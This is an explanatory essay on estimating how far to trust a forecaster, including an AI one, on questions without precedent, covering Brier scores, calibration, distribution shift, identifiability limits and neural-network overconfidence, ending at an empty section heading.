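# Forecasting without precedent: estimating how reliable a judgement is outside the range of past experience

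## Judging a forecaster where it has no record

A forecaster is any person, crowd or AI system that gives a probability for an answer someone can later check. People usually decide how far to trust a forecaster by looking at its past answers, which works well when new questions resemble old ones. It works much less well for questions about, for example, a new technology or a date so distant that no forecast made that far ahead can be checked yet.

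Suppose an office has put 400 yes/no questions, whose answers are now known, to an AI forecaster, and it got 320 (80%) right. The office now has 40 questions about a kind of event that has never occurred, and it must decide how far to rely on the forecaster's answers. If the 40 were a random draw from the same source as the 400, and resolved independently, the office could expect about 32 right answers and seldom fewer than 27. But they are not drawn that way, and the 80% figure does not show how much that matters. AI forecasters are now roughly level with the best people on familiar questions, but that doesn't help much either. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts them equal or ahead, while *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts professionals ahead by a statistically insignificant margin. The office needs to know how this success decays on other kinds of question,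 which Alexander identifies as an open problem.

The office has to forecast the event and also forecast how reliable that forecast is, and these two tasks are easily confused. In *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, a history of how the European weather centre came to issue probabilities, Palmer (2018) recalls the meteorologist Henk Tennekes's dictum that "no forecast is complete without a forecast of the forecast skill". Palmer agreed that this would be valuable but thought its value would always be rather limited. His example is the storm of October 1987, which struck southern England with hurricane-force gusts after a forecast of a fairly calm day. Knowing that their forecast was likely to be far off would have given the forecasters a reason for caution, but it would not have warned them of a storm.

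If the office learns that its forecaster will be right on only 24 of the 40 questions, it has good reason to keep its plans flexible, but it does not know which 16 answers are wrong. (An accuracy well below 50% would be more useful, since the office could reverse every answer.) Part of the confusion is that a stated probability seems to give both an answer and a measure of how reliable that answer is. A forecast of 95% shows which answer the forecaster thinks is likelier and how sure the forecaster is, but it does not show whether events forecast at 95% happen 95% of the time.

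### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the answer with the higher probability turns out to be right. It takes no account of how high that probability was, so a lucky 51% counts as much as a confident 99%. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the things a forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. The Brier score is sensitive to both. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for the US Weather Bureau's rain forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

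$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% to everything. (Brier's own version adds up the gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and its values are double these.) Here are ten invented forecasts, five at 90% and five at 20%:

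| Stated probability | Did the event happen? | Squared gap | Number of forecasts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 90% | No | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 20% | Yes | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | 4 | 0.16 |
| All | | | 10 | 1.65 |

The Brier score is 1.65 / 10 = 0.165. Four of the five "yes" answers and four of the five "no" answers were right, so accuracy is 80%, as in the office's record. Calibration is perfect at 20%, where one event in five happened, and ten points off at 90%, where four in five happened.

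Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability $q$ but states $p$ can expect a score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. Someone who believes 70% and rounds it up to 100% expects 0.30 where honesty would have brought 0.21. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

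A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative, though. Brier scored ten rain forecasts by hand, and it rained on three of those occasions. A forecaster who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, and would have been 70% accurate by always leaning towards "no rain", but would have given no indication of when it would rain. On Brier's doubled scale, that constant forecast scores 0.42, worse than the 0.19 for the actual forecasts.

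If 320 of the office's 400 questions resolved "no", a forecaster that answered 20% to every question would also have been right 80% of the time. It would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16, slightly better than the 0.165 in the table. So the office should check how its old questions resolved before worrying about new ones.

Splitting the Brier score into three parts brings the difference into the open. The standard split, which Murphy published in 1973, puts forecasts with the same stated probability into groups. Group $k$ has $n_k$ forecasts at probability $p_k$, the event happens in a share $\bar{o}_k$ of them, and $\bar{o}$ is the base rate, the share over all $N$ questions:

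$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}}$$

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who states the overall frequency every time, whom Merkle and Hartman (2018) call a base rate judge in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. It depends on the questions, not the forecaster. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates cases that turn out differently, so higher is better. The calibration term measures miscalibration, so lower is better. The forecaster in the table scores 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.165, and the constant 20% forecaster scores 0.16 − 0 + 0 = 0.16. The scores are almost the same, but only the forecaster in the table can tell one question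 from another.

Calibration is also easier to repair. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can always fix it in principle, but can't add resolution. In the table, replacing every 90% with 80% lowers the score by 0.005, to 0.16. That drop is exactly the calibration term, and the remaining gap between 0.16 and the base rate judge's 0.25 is the resolution. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the whole split this way. But the correction comes from resolved questions, so the office can recalibrate on its 400 but has nothing to recalibrate on for the 40.

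When a record mixes topics, as the office's does, the split depends on how the questions are worded. Merkle and Hartman note that a base rate is meaningful for rainy days, but "yes" is an arbitrary label when one question is about an election and the next about a disease count. Rewording "Will the government survive the year?" as "Will the government fall?" does not change the Brier score, but it changes the base rate, and with it the calibration and resolution terms. They propose averaging the split over many ways of choosing which answer to each question counts as "yes". The office's check on how its old questions came out has the same weakness, so it is safer to make that check topic by topic.

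Much of the machine-learning literature reports expected calibration error (ECE) instead. It uses confidence, the probability of whichever answer the forecaster favours, so a 20% forecast counts as 80% confidence in "no". With forecasts in groups of similar confidence,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\bigr|.$$

In the table, the 90% group is off by 0.10 and the 80% group by 0, so the ECE is 0.05. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) warn in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and that a forecaster who always states the base rate gets a perfect value. ECE also requires plenty of data. Forty questions split into ten equal groups leave four per group, and the accuracy of a group that small can easily be 20 points off by chance.

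### Ways in which a question can lack precedent

All of these measures describe a forecaster's performance on a particular set of questions. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that a forecaster who is well calibrated on one set cannot, in general, also be well calibrated on another where the outcomes have different frequencies. How well a record carries over therefore depends on how the new questions differ from the old. Here $x$ stands for everything the forecaster can see about a question and $y$ for the answer.

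The mildest case is a new mix of familiar questions. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the frequencies of different $x$ change while the chance of each answer given $x$, written $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Suppose 300 of the office's 400 questions were about elections, with 85% right, and 100 were about share prices, with 65% right. If a new batch has 10 questions on elections and 30 on share prices, the office can weight each topic's past accuracy by its share of the batch and expect 70% right before any of the questions resolve. The method needs every kind of question in the new batch to appear in the record. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. What counts as a cat hasn't changed, but the program's training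 examples include no cartoons to give extra weight to.

Outcomes can also become more or less common while each outcome still looks the same, so that $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ does not. This is label shift, also called prior probability shift or target shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia detector built in August, when one X-ray in a thousand shows the disease, and still in use during a winter outbreak. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray during the outbreak, but a doubtful X-ray is much more likely to mean pneumonia.

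Label shift can ruin calibration without changing accuracy. The forecaster in the table gives a probability of 90% to four-fifths of the events that happen and one-fifth of those that do not. If it moves to a setting where the event happens in 10 questions out of 100 instead of 50, it gives 90% on 26 questions, and the event happens in 8 of them, or 31%. Accuracy is still 80%, because its error rate is the same whether or not the event happens, so an office that tracked only accuracy would miss the problem. The Brier score is 0.188, about twice as bad as the 0.09 from forecasting 10% every time.

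In concept shift, the relation between evidence and answer changes, so the same $x$ now corresponds to a different $y$. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States, so a program that has learned the right word in one region gets it wrong in another. The chapter also describes a lender who finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender starts approving loans based on shoes, all the applicants wear Oxfords, and shoes no longer predict repayment. This second example should worry the office more, because acting on a forecast can be enough to break the pattern behind it.

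The outcome can also be of a new type. If the cat-and-dog program is shown a rabbit, neither of its answers is right. Ovadia and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the input is unusual but the true answer is still on the list. The office's 40 questions fall between the two, because "yes" is on the list but has never been the right answer for this kind of event. Lipton and colleagues' correction for label shift requires past examples of every outcome that can now occur, so it can't be used here. A rule of always answering "no" has been right about such events every time so far, and it will stay right until one happens.

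A forecast can also go beyond past experience by looking much further ahead, even when its subject is familiar. Someone who can predict which shops on a street will close this year has given little evidence that they can predict which will be there in 25 years. More can happen in that time, and the record needed to judge such forecasts builds up very slowly. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that became fully resolvable only in 2022. Some of the 1997 questions, about nuclear war within a century, will not resolve until 2097.

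Some questions have answers that nobody can check. Alexander's example is whether electing a particular party harms the economy. If that party wins, we can check a forecast that the economy will be bad. But voters may have chosen the party because the economy was already bad, so a correct forecast would not show that the party did any harm. Settling the causal question would require observing the same years with the other party in office. Accuracy on such questions cannot be measured, so an evaluator can at most test the forecaster on closely related questions that can be checked.

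These kinds of novelty can occur together, and each comes in degrees. Researchers call a question out of distribution when it is unlike those in the training data or the past record, but there is no sharp boundary. A photograph can be turned by five degrees or by ninety. Camera lenses wear gradually, and most of today's news is about the same things as last month's. An event that has never occurred may still involve governments and companies that appear in many of the office's 400 questions. Asking in which respects the 40 questions are new, and by how much, is probably more useful than asking whether they are new.

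### The order of the procedures

The office should start by recognising that no method can establish accuracy in advance without some assumption linking the new questions to the old ones. The easiest step after that is to look at the forecaster's stated confidence, allowing for how confidence tends to go wrong on unfamiliar questions. The office can then estimate accuracy from unlabelled questions, whose answers nobody yet knows, and check the forecasts against one another for contradictions. With more time, it can hold back whole kinds of question from the old record, test how accurately the forecaster answers them, and compare the result with how far ahead people have been able to forecast with skill. It will still need to estimate the probability of the event itself without a reference class (a set of similar past cases) to take a frequency from. Once the first of the 40 questions resolve,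 the office can start correcting its estimate of the forecaster's accuracy.

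## What cannot be known before any outcomes arrive

Any estimate of the forecaster's accuracy on unresolved questions depends on an assumption about how those questions relate to the ones already resolved, and different reasonable assumptions give different estimates.

### One batch of answers, two accuracies

Suppose the forecaster answered "yes" to 240 of the 400 old questions and was right on 180 of them (75%). It answered "no" to the other 160 and was right on 140 (87.5%), so it was right on 320 overall, or 80%. The office now gives it a large batch of new questions, less unusual than the 40 but still unresolved. It answers "yes" to 78% of them, up from 60%.

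Perhaps the batch simply contains more questions of the sort that deserve a "yes", and each kind of call is as trustworthy as before. This is covariate shift in its simplest form, with the forecaster's call standing in for everything it can see about the question. Accuracy is then

$$0.78 \times 0.75 + 0.22 \times 0.875 = 0.7775.$$

Or perhaps "yes" outcomes have become more common, and the forecaster recognises each outcome as well as it ever did. This is label shift. In the old record 200 questions resolved "yes", and the forecaster caught 180 of them (90%). It also caught 140 of the 200 that resolved "no" (70%), and wrongly said "yes" to the remaining 30%. If a share $q$ of the new questions will resolve "yes", then

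$$0.9q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.78,$$

which gives $q = 0.8$. Accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.86$.

| | Old record | New batch, covariate shift | New batch, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered "yes" | 60% | 78% | 78% |
| "Yes" calls that are right | 75% | 75% | 92.3% |
| "No" calls that are right | 87.5% | 87.5% | 63.6% |
| Questions that resolve "yes" | 50% | 61.25% | 80% |
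| Accuracy | 80% | 77.75% | 86% |

The forecaster's answers are the same whether it has become slightly worse, as one assumption implies, or clearly better, as the other implies. Asking it more unresolved questions would only measure the 78% more precisely. With no assumption at all, its accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%, because the old record doesn't rule out that every new answer is the opposite of what the forecaster expects.

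The choice between assuming covariate shift and assuming label shift has to come from knowledge of the subject. Covariate shift is more plausible when the evidence comes first and helps cause the outcome, as a government's majority helps it survive. Label shift is more plausible when the outcome produces the evidence, as pneumonia produces a shadow on an X-ray. The wording and background of the new questions can sometimes help too. Under label shift, the new questions should look like a blend of old questions that resolved "yes" and old questions that resolved "no". If they don't, the office can drop that assumption. Covariate shift has no similar check, because it is compatible with any mix of questions that the old record covers.

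An office that doesn't want to choose can make the weaker assumption that neither kind of call has become more than 10 percentage points less reliable. Accuracy is then at least 67.75%. Even this assumption is hard to justify for the 40 questions, because they are about an event that has never occurred.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the difficulty is general. Suppose the office knows perfectly both $p_s(x,y)$, the distribution of the old questions with their answers, and $p_t(x)$, the distribution of the new questions without them. Proposition 1 states that accuracy on the new questions is identifiable, meaning that only one value is possible, if and only if only one possibility remains for $p_t(y \mid x)$, the chance of each answer given the question. The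 office can rule out other possibilities only by making assumptions about the shift.

If only one $p_t(y \mid x)$ is possible, the office can use it to calculate how often a given forecaster will be wrong. To prove the converse, suppose that two versions of the world, A and B, both fit everything the office knows but disagree about some of the new questions. Say these questions have a 70% chance of "yes" in A and 40% in B. A forecaster that answers "no" to all of them will be wrong 70% of the time in A and 40% in B. (Where A gives the lower chance of "yes", the forecaster answers "yes" instead, and again does worse in A.) The forecaster's error rate therefore differs between A and B, but the office has the same information in both, so no calculation from that information can give the right error rate in both.

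This proof uses a forecaster chosen to suit the disagreement, so the result applies to methods that have to work for any forecaster. For one forecaster, the differences between A and B may cancel out. An assumption about the forecaster can also replace an assumption about the world. For example, if the office assumes that the stated probabilities will still be calibrated on the new questions, accuracy equals average confidence. The estimation method that Garg and colleagues propose also relies on a link between confidence and correctness.

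They conclude that identifying a predictor's accuracy is, in general, as hard as identifying the best possible predictor. An office that could work out the accuracy of any possible forecaster would already know the right probability for every question.

Their Corollary 1 is that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. They illustrate this with an example similar to the one above, using two overlapping bell curves in place of "yes" and "no" questions. A method that gets the error right under covariate shift gets it wrong under label shift, and vice versa. Garg and colleagues say that the two error rates differ for every forecaster, which is slightly too strong, because both assumptions would give 80% if the office's forecaster had been right on 80% of the "yes" questions and 80% of the "no" questions in its evenly split record. The wrong assumption distorts the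 office's estimate most when its forecaster is much better at one answer than the other. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating performance without answers commonly assume that $P(y \mid x)$ has not changed, which is the assumption behind the 77.75%.

The covariate shift assumption can also be true without being useful. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies a program that learns from old questions with answers, sees new questions, and has to predict their answers. In one example, the questions are evenly spaced points on a line. The old questions are the odd-numbered points, all answered "no", and the new questions are the even-numbered points, whose answers are all "yes". Every new question is next to an old one, and covariate shift holds because no point is in both sets, so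 no point has changed its answer. A program that learned from the old questions would still get nearly all the new ones wrong.

The general proof builds on this by comparing two worlds, one where the answer at every even point is "yes" and one where it is "no". The program receives the same data in both, so whatever it predicts, its error rates at those points in the two worlds add up to 100%. In at least one world, it is therefore wrong at least half the time. The argument applies to any program, however clever.

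The same paper shows how badly this can affect reweighting, the method of giving more weight to old questions that resemble the new ones. In its example, the old questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the answer is "yes" everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9. The program sets a cut-off, predicting "yes" below it and "no" above. Without reweighting, the best cut-off is 0.7, which is wrong on only a tenth of the old questions. The new questions all fall between 0.9 and 1. Reweighting favours the old questions in that range, where the answer was "yes", so it moves the cut-off to 1. The program cannot determine whether the new answers are also "yes". If they are, reweighting reduces the error from 100% to 0, but if they are "no", it raises the error from 0 to 100%.

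Ben-David and colleagues considered two assumptions besides covariate shift: that the new questions resemble the old ones, and that some rule available to the program does well on both sets. These two together are enough for successful learning, but covariate shift with only one of them is not. This matters for forecasting because no two forecasting questions are exactly alike. The office can hardly ever observe the same question changing its answer, so its records will rarely contradict covariate shift, read literally, but assuming it doesn't help the office either. When the office weighted its past accuracy by topic, it relied mainly on a further assumption, that one election question is much like another for this forecaster.

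Collecting more unanswered questions does not remove these limits. According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), assumptions reduce the set of possible worlds that fit the data, while more unanswered questions only improve our knowledge of the questions themselves. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) gives a minimum number of answers that an evaluator needs. This minimum depends on the VC dimension of the rules that might govern the true answers, which is the size of the largest set of questions for which those rules can produce every possible combination of answers. With fewer answers than the minimum, an evaluator cannot reduce its error to zero, however many unanswered questions it has.

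### How slowly outcomes settle the matter

Resolved questions do provide the missing information, but the office needs more of them than people tend to expect. Suppose the forecaster has given 70% to 50 different events. If it is perfectly calibrated, about 35 of them should happen, with a 95% margin on the observed share of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.127,$$

or about 13 points. Anything from 29 to 41 events would be unremarkable. A forecaster whose 70% really means 60% would land in that range about two times in three.

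Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes $1.96^2 \times 0.21 / 0.05^2 \approx 323$ forecasts, all at 70%. The office's whole record has only 400 questions across all probability levels. The required number grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin takes four times as many forecasts. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* gives a bound of the same form that holds for any distribution of questions, as long as the resolved questions are a fresh sample from it.

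These figures also assume the outcomes are independent, but forecasts about the same war or economy tend to be right or wrong together. If the 50 forecasts fall into five groups of ten, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.3, they carry about as much information as 13 or 14 independent forecasts, and the margin is 24 points. Correlation is a particular worry for the 40 questions because they all concern one kind of event.

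The office can distinguish between the two assumptions sooner if it keeps separate tallies for "yes" and "no" calls from the start. It needs roughly 180 resolved questions to tell an overall accuracy of 77.75% from one of 86%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the two assumptions differ much more on the "yes" calls, which are right 75% of the time under covariate shift and 92.3% under label shift. Roughly 40 resolved "yes" calls, from about 50 questions, would be enough to tell those apart.

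Rare events are much worse. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 2% chance each year and another gives it 0.2%. After 20 years without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the second forecaster by

$$\left(\frac{0.998}{0.98}\right)^{20} \approx 1.44,$$

or about 1.4 to 1. Someone who started with no preference between them should now give the lower forecast a 59% chance of being the better one. It would take about 165 quiet years to reach odds of 20 to 1. A single catastrophe moves the odds by 10 to 1 in the other direction, as much as about 126 quiet years had moved them. Twenty quiet years don't even rule out a much larger risk, since an event with a 10% chance each year has a 12% chance of staying away for that long.

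Better forecasters of rare events therefore have worse track records for long periods. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, notes that "predict no change" might do well until a change happens. The paper's example is a world with a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic or other large catastrophe, so that one happens every 50 years on average. Until one happens, people who say 2% have a poorer record than people who say almost 0%.

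Even after outcomes arrive, the Brier score barely separates forecasters who gave very different probabilities to a rare event. Over 49 quiet years and one catastrophe, a forecaster who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% every year scores 0.0196, and one who put it at 0.2% scores 0.0199.

Sempere also suspects that forecasters pick up habits from short-term questions, such as expecting things to change more slowly than people think, without knowing where the habits came from. If so, some of the office's 80% may come from a general lean towards the status quo. When the office checks how its old questions resolved, it should also check how well the forecaster did on the questions where something changed.

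### Calibration without knowledge

Since the 1980s, statisticians have studied whether a long record of good calibration shows that a forecaster understands its own limits, and their results are mostly discouraging.

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) shows that a coherent Bayesian forecaster must expect its own forecasts to be well calibrated. Such a forecaster's probabilities obey the laws of probability, and it updates them as outcomes arrive. Suppose it states a probability of rain for tomorrow each day, and learns the outcome before making the next forecast. A set of days is then chosen by any rule that uses only information available before each outcome, such as "all days with a forecast near 30%". Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain that, if the set grows forever, the share of rainy days in it will approach the average forecast. According to the forecaster's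 own probabilities, each forecast is neither too high nor too low on average, given everything that has happened so far, so the errors must cancel out in the long run.

This theorem is about the forecaster's beliefs, not the weather. It implies that a coherent forecaster gives zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run. Suppose that each day the forecaster names a temperature that it thinks tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to fall above or below, and over many days 80% of the maximums fall above. It has to attribute this to bad luck. It cannot adjust its future forecasts to match the record, because it would then be giving two different probabilities to the same event on the same information.

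Dawid found this hard to accept, and concluded that people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical system, and revise them when they clash with the record, even if this makes them incoherent. The problem is milder when the forecaster is a system, such as a program for medical diagnosis. Nobody assumed it was infallible, so its users can adjust or replace it without contradicting themselves. The office is in this position. Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's article, was less troubled by the theorem. Kadane argued that coherence is only internal consistency, and that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent.

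The theorem also depends on feedback. If the office's forecaster answers all 40 questions before learning any outcomes, it can be coherent and still doubt that its answers will be calibrated, because one mistaken idea about how such events come about could distort all of them.

*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proves that no coherent forecaster can stay calibrated whatever happens, a possibility that Dawid had doubted but not ruled out. For any coherent forecaster, Oakes constructs a world in which the real chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. For example, the chance might be 80% when the forecast is 30%, and 20% when the forecast is 80%. The forecaster is then miscalibrated at every level, however many forecasts it makes. This world is artificial, but a forecast that people act on can have a similar effect, as with the lender whose applicants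 all changed their shoes.

Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) shows a way around Oakes's result that weakens calibration as a test even more. It treats forecasting as a game in which Nature chooses the outcomes to make the forecasts miscalibrated. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can always succeed, for instance by sending rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping the day dry otherwise. But if the forecaster chooses its forecasts partly at random, so that Nature knows the method and the past but not today's draw, it can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies, whatever Nature does.

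*Calibration*, a later survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives a short proof. Suppose first that Nature has to announce its strategy, including any randomising. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest value in a fixed set, such as whole percentages. Over a long enough run, these forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated, so the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy of Nature's. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then implies that the forecaster has one randomised strategy that does just as well whatever strategy Nature uses, even if Nature doesn't announce it.

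The forecaster in this proof can be calibrated in the long run without any knowledge of weather, but this takes many forecasts. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the error of such randomised methods shrinks, in general, no faster than one over the square root of the number of forecasts.

Stricter tests help less than one might hope. An examiner could also require calibration on even-numbered days, on days after rain, and on many other sets of days. Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Sandroni that covers all tests of this kind. If a test ends after a finite number of forecasts, and a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would almost certainly pass it, then some method can pass it with the same near-certainty without any knowledge of the subject.

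Foster and Vohra describe some ways around this. Some tests can pick out a forecaster who knows the true probabilities from a group, provided the group includes one. If it doesn't, every forecaster in it may pass. An ignorant forecaster could pass another test only by factoring large numbers efficiently, so bluffing may take more computing power than anyone has.

The developers of the office's forecaster probably built it to predict events, not to defeat an examiner. But they may well have recalibrated it on past questions, and that alone can produce a good calibration record. The usual correction replaces each stated probability with how often events given that probability have happened so far. Foster and Hart (2022) show in *Calibeating* that this works even while forecasts are still coming in. In the long run it lowers the Brier score by at least the amount of the original miscalibration,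 for any sequence of outcomes. Like the randomised methods, it needs outcomes, and the 40 questions have none yet. Foster and Vohra describe calibration as a guarantee that forecasts will agree with past outcomes, which is a much weaker property than agreement with future ones.

When a forecaster has a good calibration record, the office should ask how they achieved it, and give more weight to how well they distinguished one case from another. Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score because nobody can reduce it to zero without finding real patterns in the outcomes. The score also depends on the questions, so it is most useful for comparing forecasters who answered the same ones.

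The office can set up such a comparison with little effort by running a simple forecaster alongside its AI forecaster. Dawid describes a working version of the base rate judge, which uses only past outcomes and gives a probability of $(r+1)/(n+2)$ after $r$ events in $n$ trials. After rain on 3 days out of 10, its forecast is 4/12, or 33%. If the AI forecaster scores no better than this simple forecaster on a topic, its good calibration there is no evidence that it understands the topic.

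## Reading a model's confidence on unfamiliar questions

The office's easiest option is to put its 40 questions to the forecaster and see how confident the answers are. If the stated probabilities are still calibrated, an average confidence of 85% would mean about 34 right answers. The office could also check whether the questions are unfamiliar to the forecaster, and whether its confidence drops when they are. In most experiments confidence drops too little, and sometimes it doesn't drop at all.

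### Detecting unfamiliar questions

A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores each question and flags any score beyond a chosen threshold. The simplest score is the forecaster's own confidence. If a forecaster is usually 90% confident but only 55% confident on a new question, that question may be unfamiliar. But the detector can also flag familiar questions, such as a fair coin toss, where 50% is the right forecast. It is more dangerous for the detector to miss an unfamiliar question because the forecaster is confident in a wrong answer.

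Other detectors measure how far a question lies from the training data. They turn each question into a list of numbers and look for the nearest training examples, which works only if those numbers capture what matters for the answer. A crude measure would treat "Will parliament pass the budget by June?" and "Will parliament pass a bill to abolish itself by June?" as similar because they share most of their words. It would also place a Welsh translation of the budget question far from the original, although the translation is no harder to forecast.

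A detector can also estimate density, meaning how probable an input would be if it came from the same source as the training data. But the most probable input may be a very odd one. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. Anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin, but by density it counts as the most normal sequence possible. Some detectors avoid these problems by learning from examples of foreign inputs, as Ovadia and colleagues point out, but someone has to supply the right examples, which nobody can do for a kind of question that has no precedent.

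Even a perfect detector would not show which answers are wrong. A question about something that has never happened can be very easy ("Will Belgium land a person on Mars this year?"), and a familiar-looking question can become hard after a concept shift, as the lender found with Oxford shoes. The available evidence may also matter more than familiarity. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an AI system that answers open-ended questions about the news using a few retrieved articles. The system was right 86–94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26–33% of the time when they didn't. So the office should also ask what evidence the forecaster has for each of the 40 questions.

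It is even harder to detect when a question is unfamiliar to a language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word or word fragment (called a token). Developers seldom publish that text, so outsiders can't measure how far a question is from it. The office can measure how far the 40 questions are from its own 400, but the model may have been trained on thousands of pages about a subject the office never asked about.

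Not knowing what a model was trained on also makes its test results hard to interpret, because a model trained on the answers looks better informed than it is. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, where some of the tests use published trivia questions. Researchers can rule out memorised outcomes by asking only about events after the training data end, but the kind of event may still be familiar.

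### How confidence fails as questions change

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues ran what they believed was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, label photographs, sort messages from online discussion groups and predict clicks on advertisements. They then gradually changed the test data by rotating and moving the digits, distorting the photographs in 16 ways (such as blur) at five strengths each, and randomly replacing a growing share of the category labels in the advertising data. They also tested inputs for which no available answer was right, such as letters for a network trained only on digits.

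Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift grew, with every method tested. The most interesting failure was temperature scaling, a popular form of recalibration that divides a network's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. With two possible answers, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1). Engineers choose the temperature that works best on examples with known answers. Calibration was then good on familiar photographs and slightly distorted ones, but the ECE rose steeply with stronger distortions. On the altered advertising data, the recalibrated network had a worse Brier score than the same network without recalibration.

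A correction fitted to familiar questions can go wrong on unfamiliar ones. Suppose the office finds that events its forecaster puts at 90% happen 80% of the time, so it lowers those forecasts to 80%. If only half of such events happen among the unfamiliar questions, the corrected forecasts are still 30 points too high.

Most of the methods gave wrong answers with high confidence on inputs completely unlike their training data. A network trained on digits, for example, would typically classify a letter as a digit with high probability.

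Ensembles performed best on most of the tests. An ensemble here averages the probabilities from several networks, ten in the main experiments, that start from different random values and train separately on the same data. Training makes the networks agree about familiar images but leaves them freer to disagree about unfamiliar ones, where averaging then lowers confidence. If one network gives an answer a 95% probability and another gives it 15%, the average is 55%. Five networks were enough for most of the benefit, and making a single network larger did not produce it.

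Ensembles did not come first on every test, and rankings from an easy test were a poor guide to harder ones. On the digits, a method that learns a range of values for each of the network's internal numbers did best, but the team struggled to make it work at all on larger problems.

Matthias Hein and colleagues explained part of this overconfidence mathematically, also in 2019. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input. Now take an input and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the score for answer $k$ is

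$$s_k = \alpha a_k + b_k,$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are constants. With two answers, the confidence in the favoured one is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the gap between the two scores. Unless the two slopes are exactly equal, the gap grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and confidence approaches 100%. If the gap is $0.4\alpha$, for example, confidence is 60% at $\alpha = 1$, 88% at $\alpha = 5$ and 99.97% at $\alpha = 20$. Temperature scaling only delays this, because the gap divided by a constant still grows without limit.

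The proof concerns inputs whose numbers can grow without limit, and blurring a photograph or asking an odd question doesn't produce inputs like that. Language models also rescale their internal numbers during processing, so the result doesn't apply to them directly. But the proof shows that a network can give reasonable outputs on all its training data without lowering its confidence on other inputs.

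### Language models in 2025 and 2026

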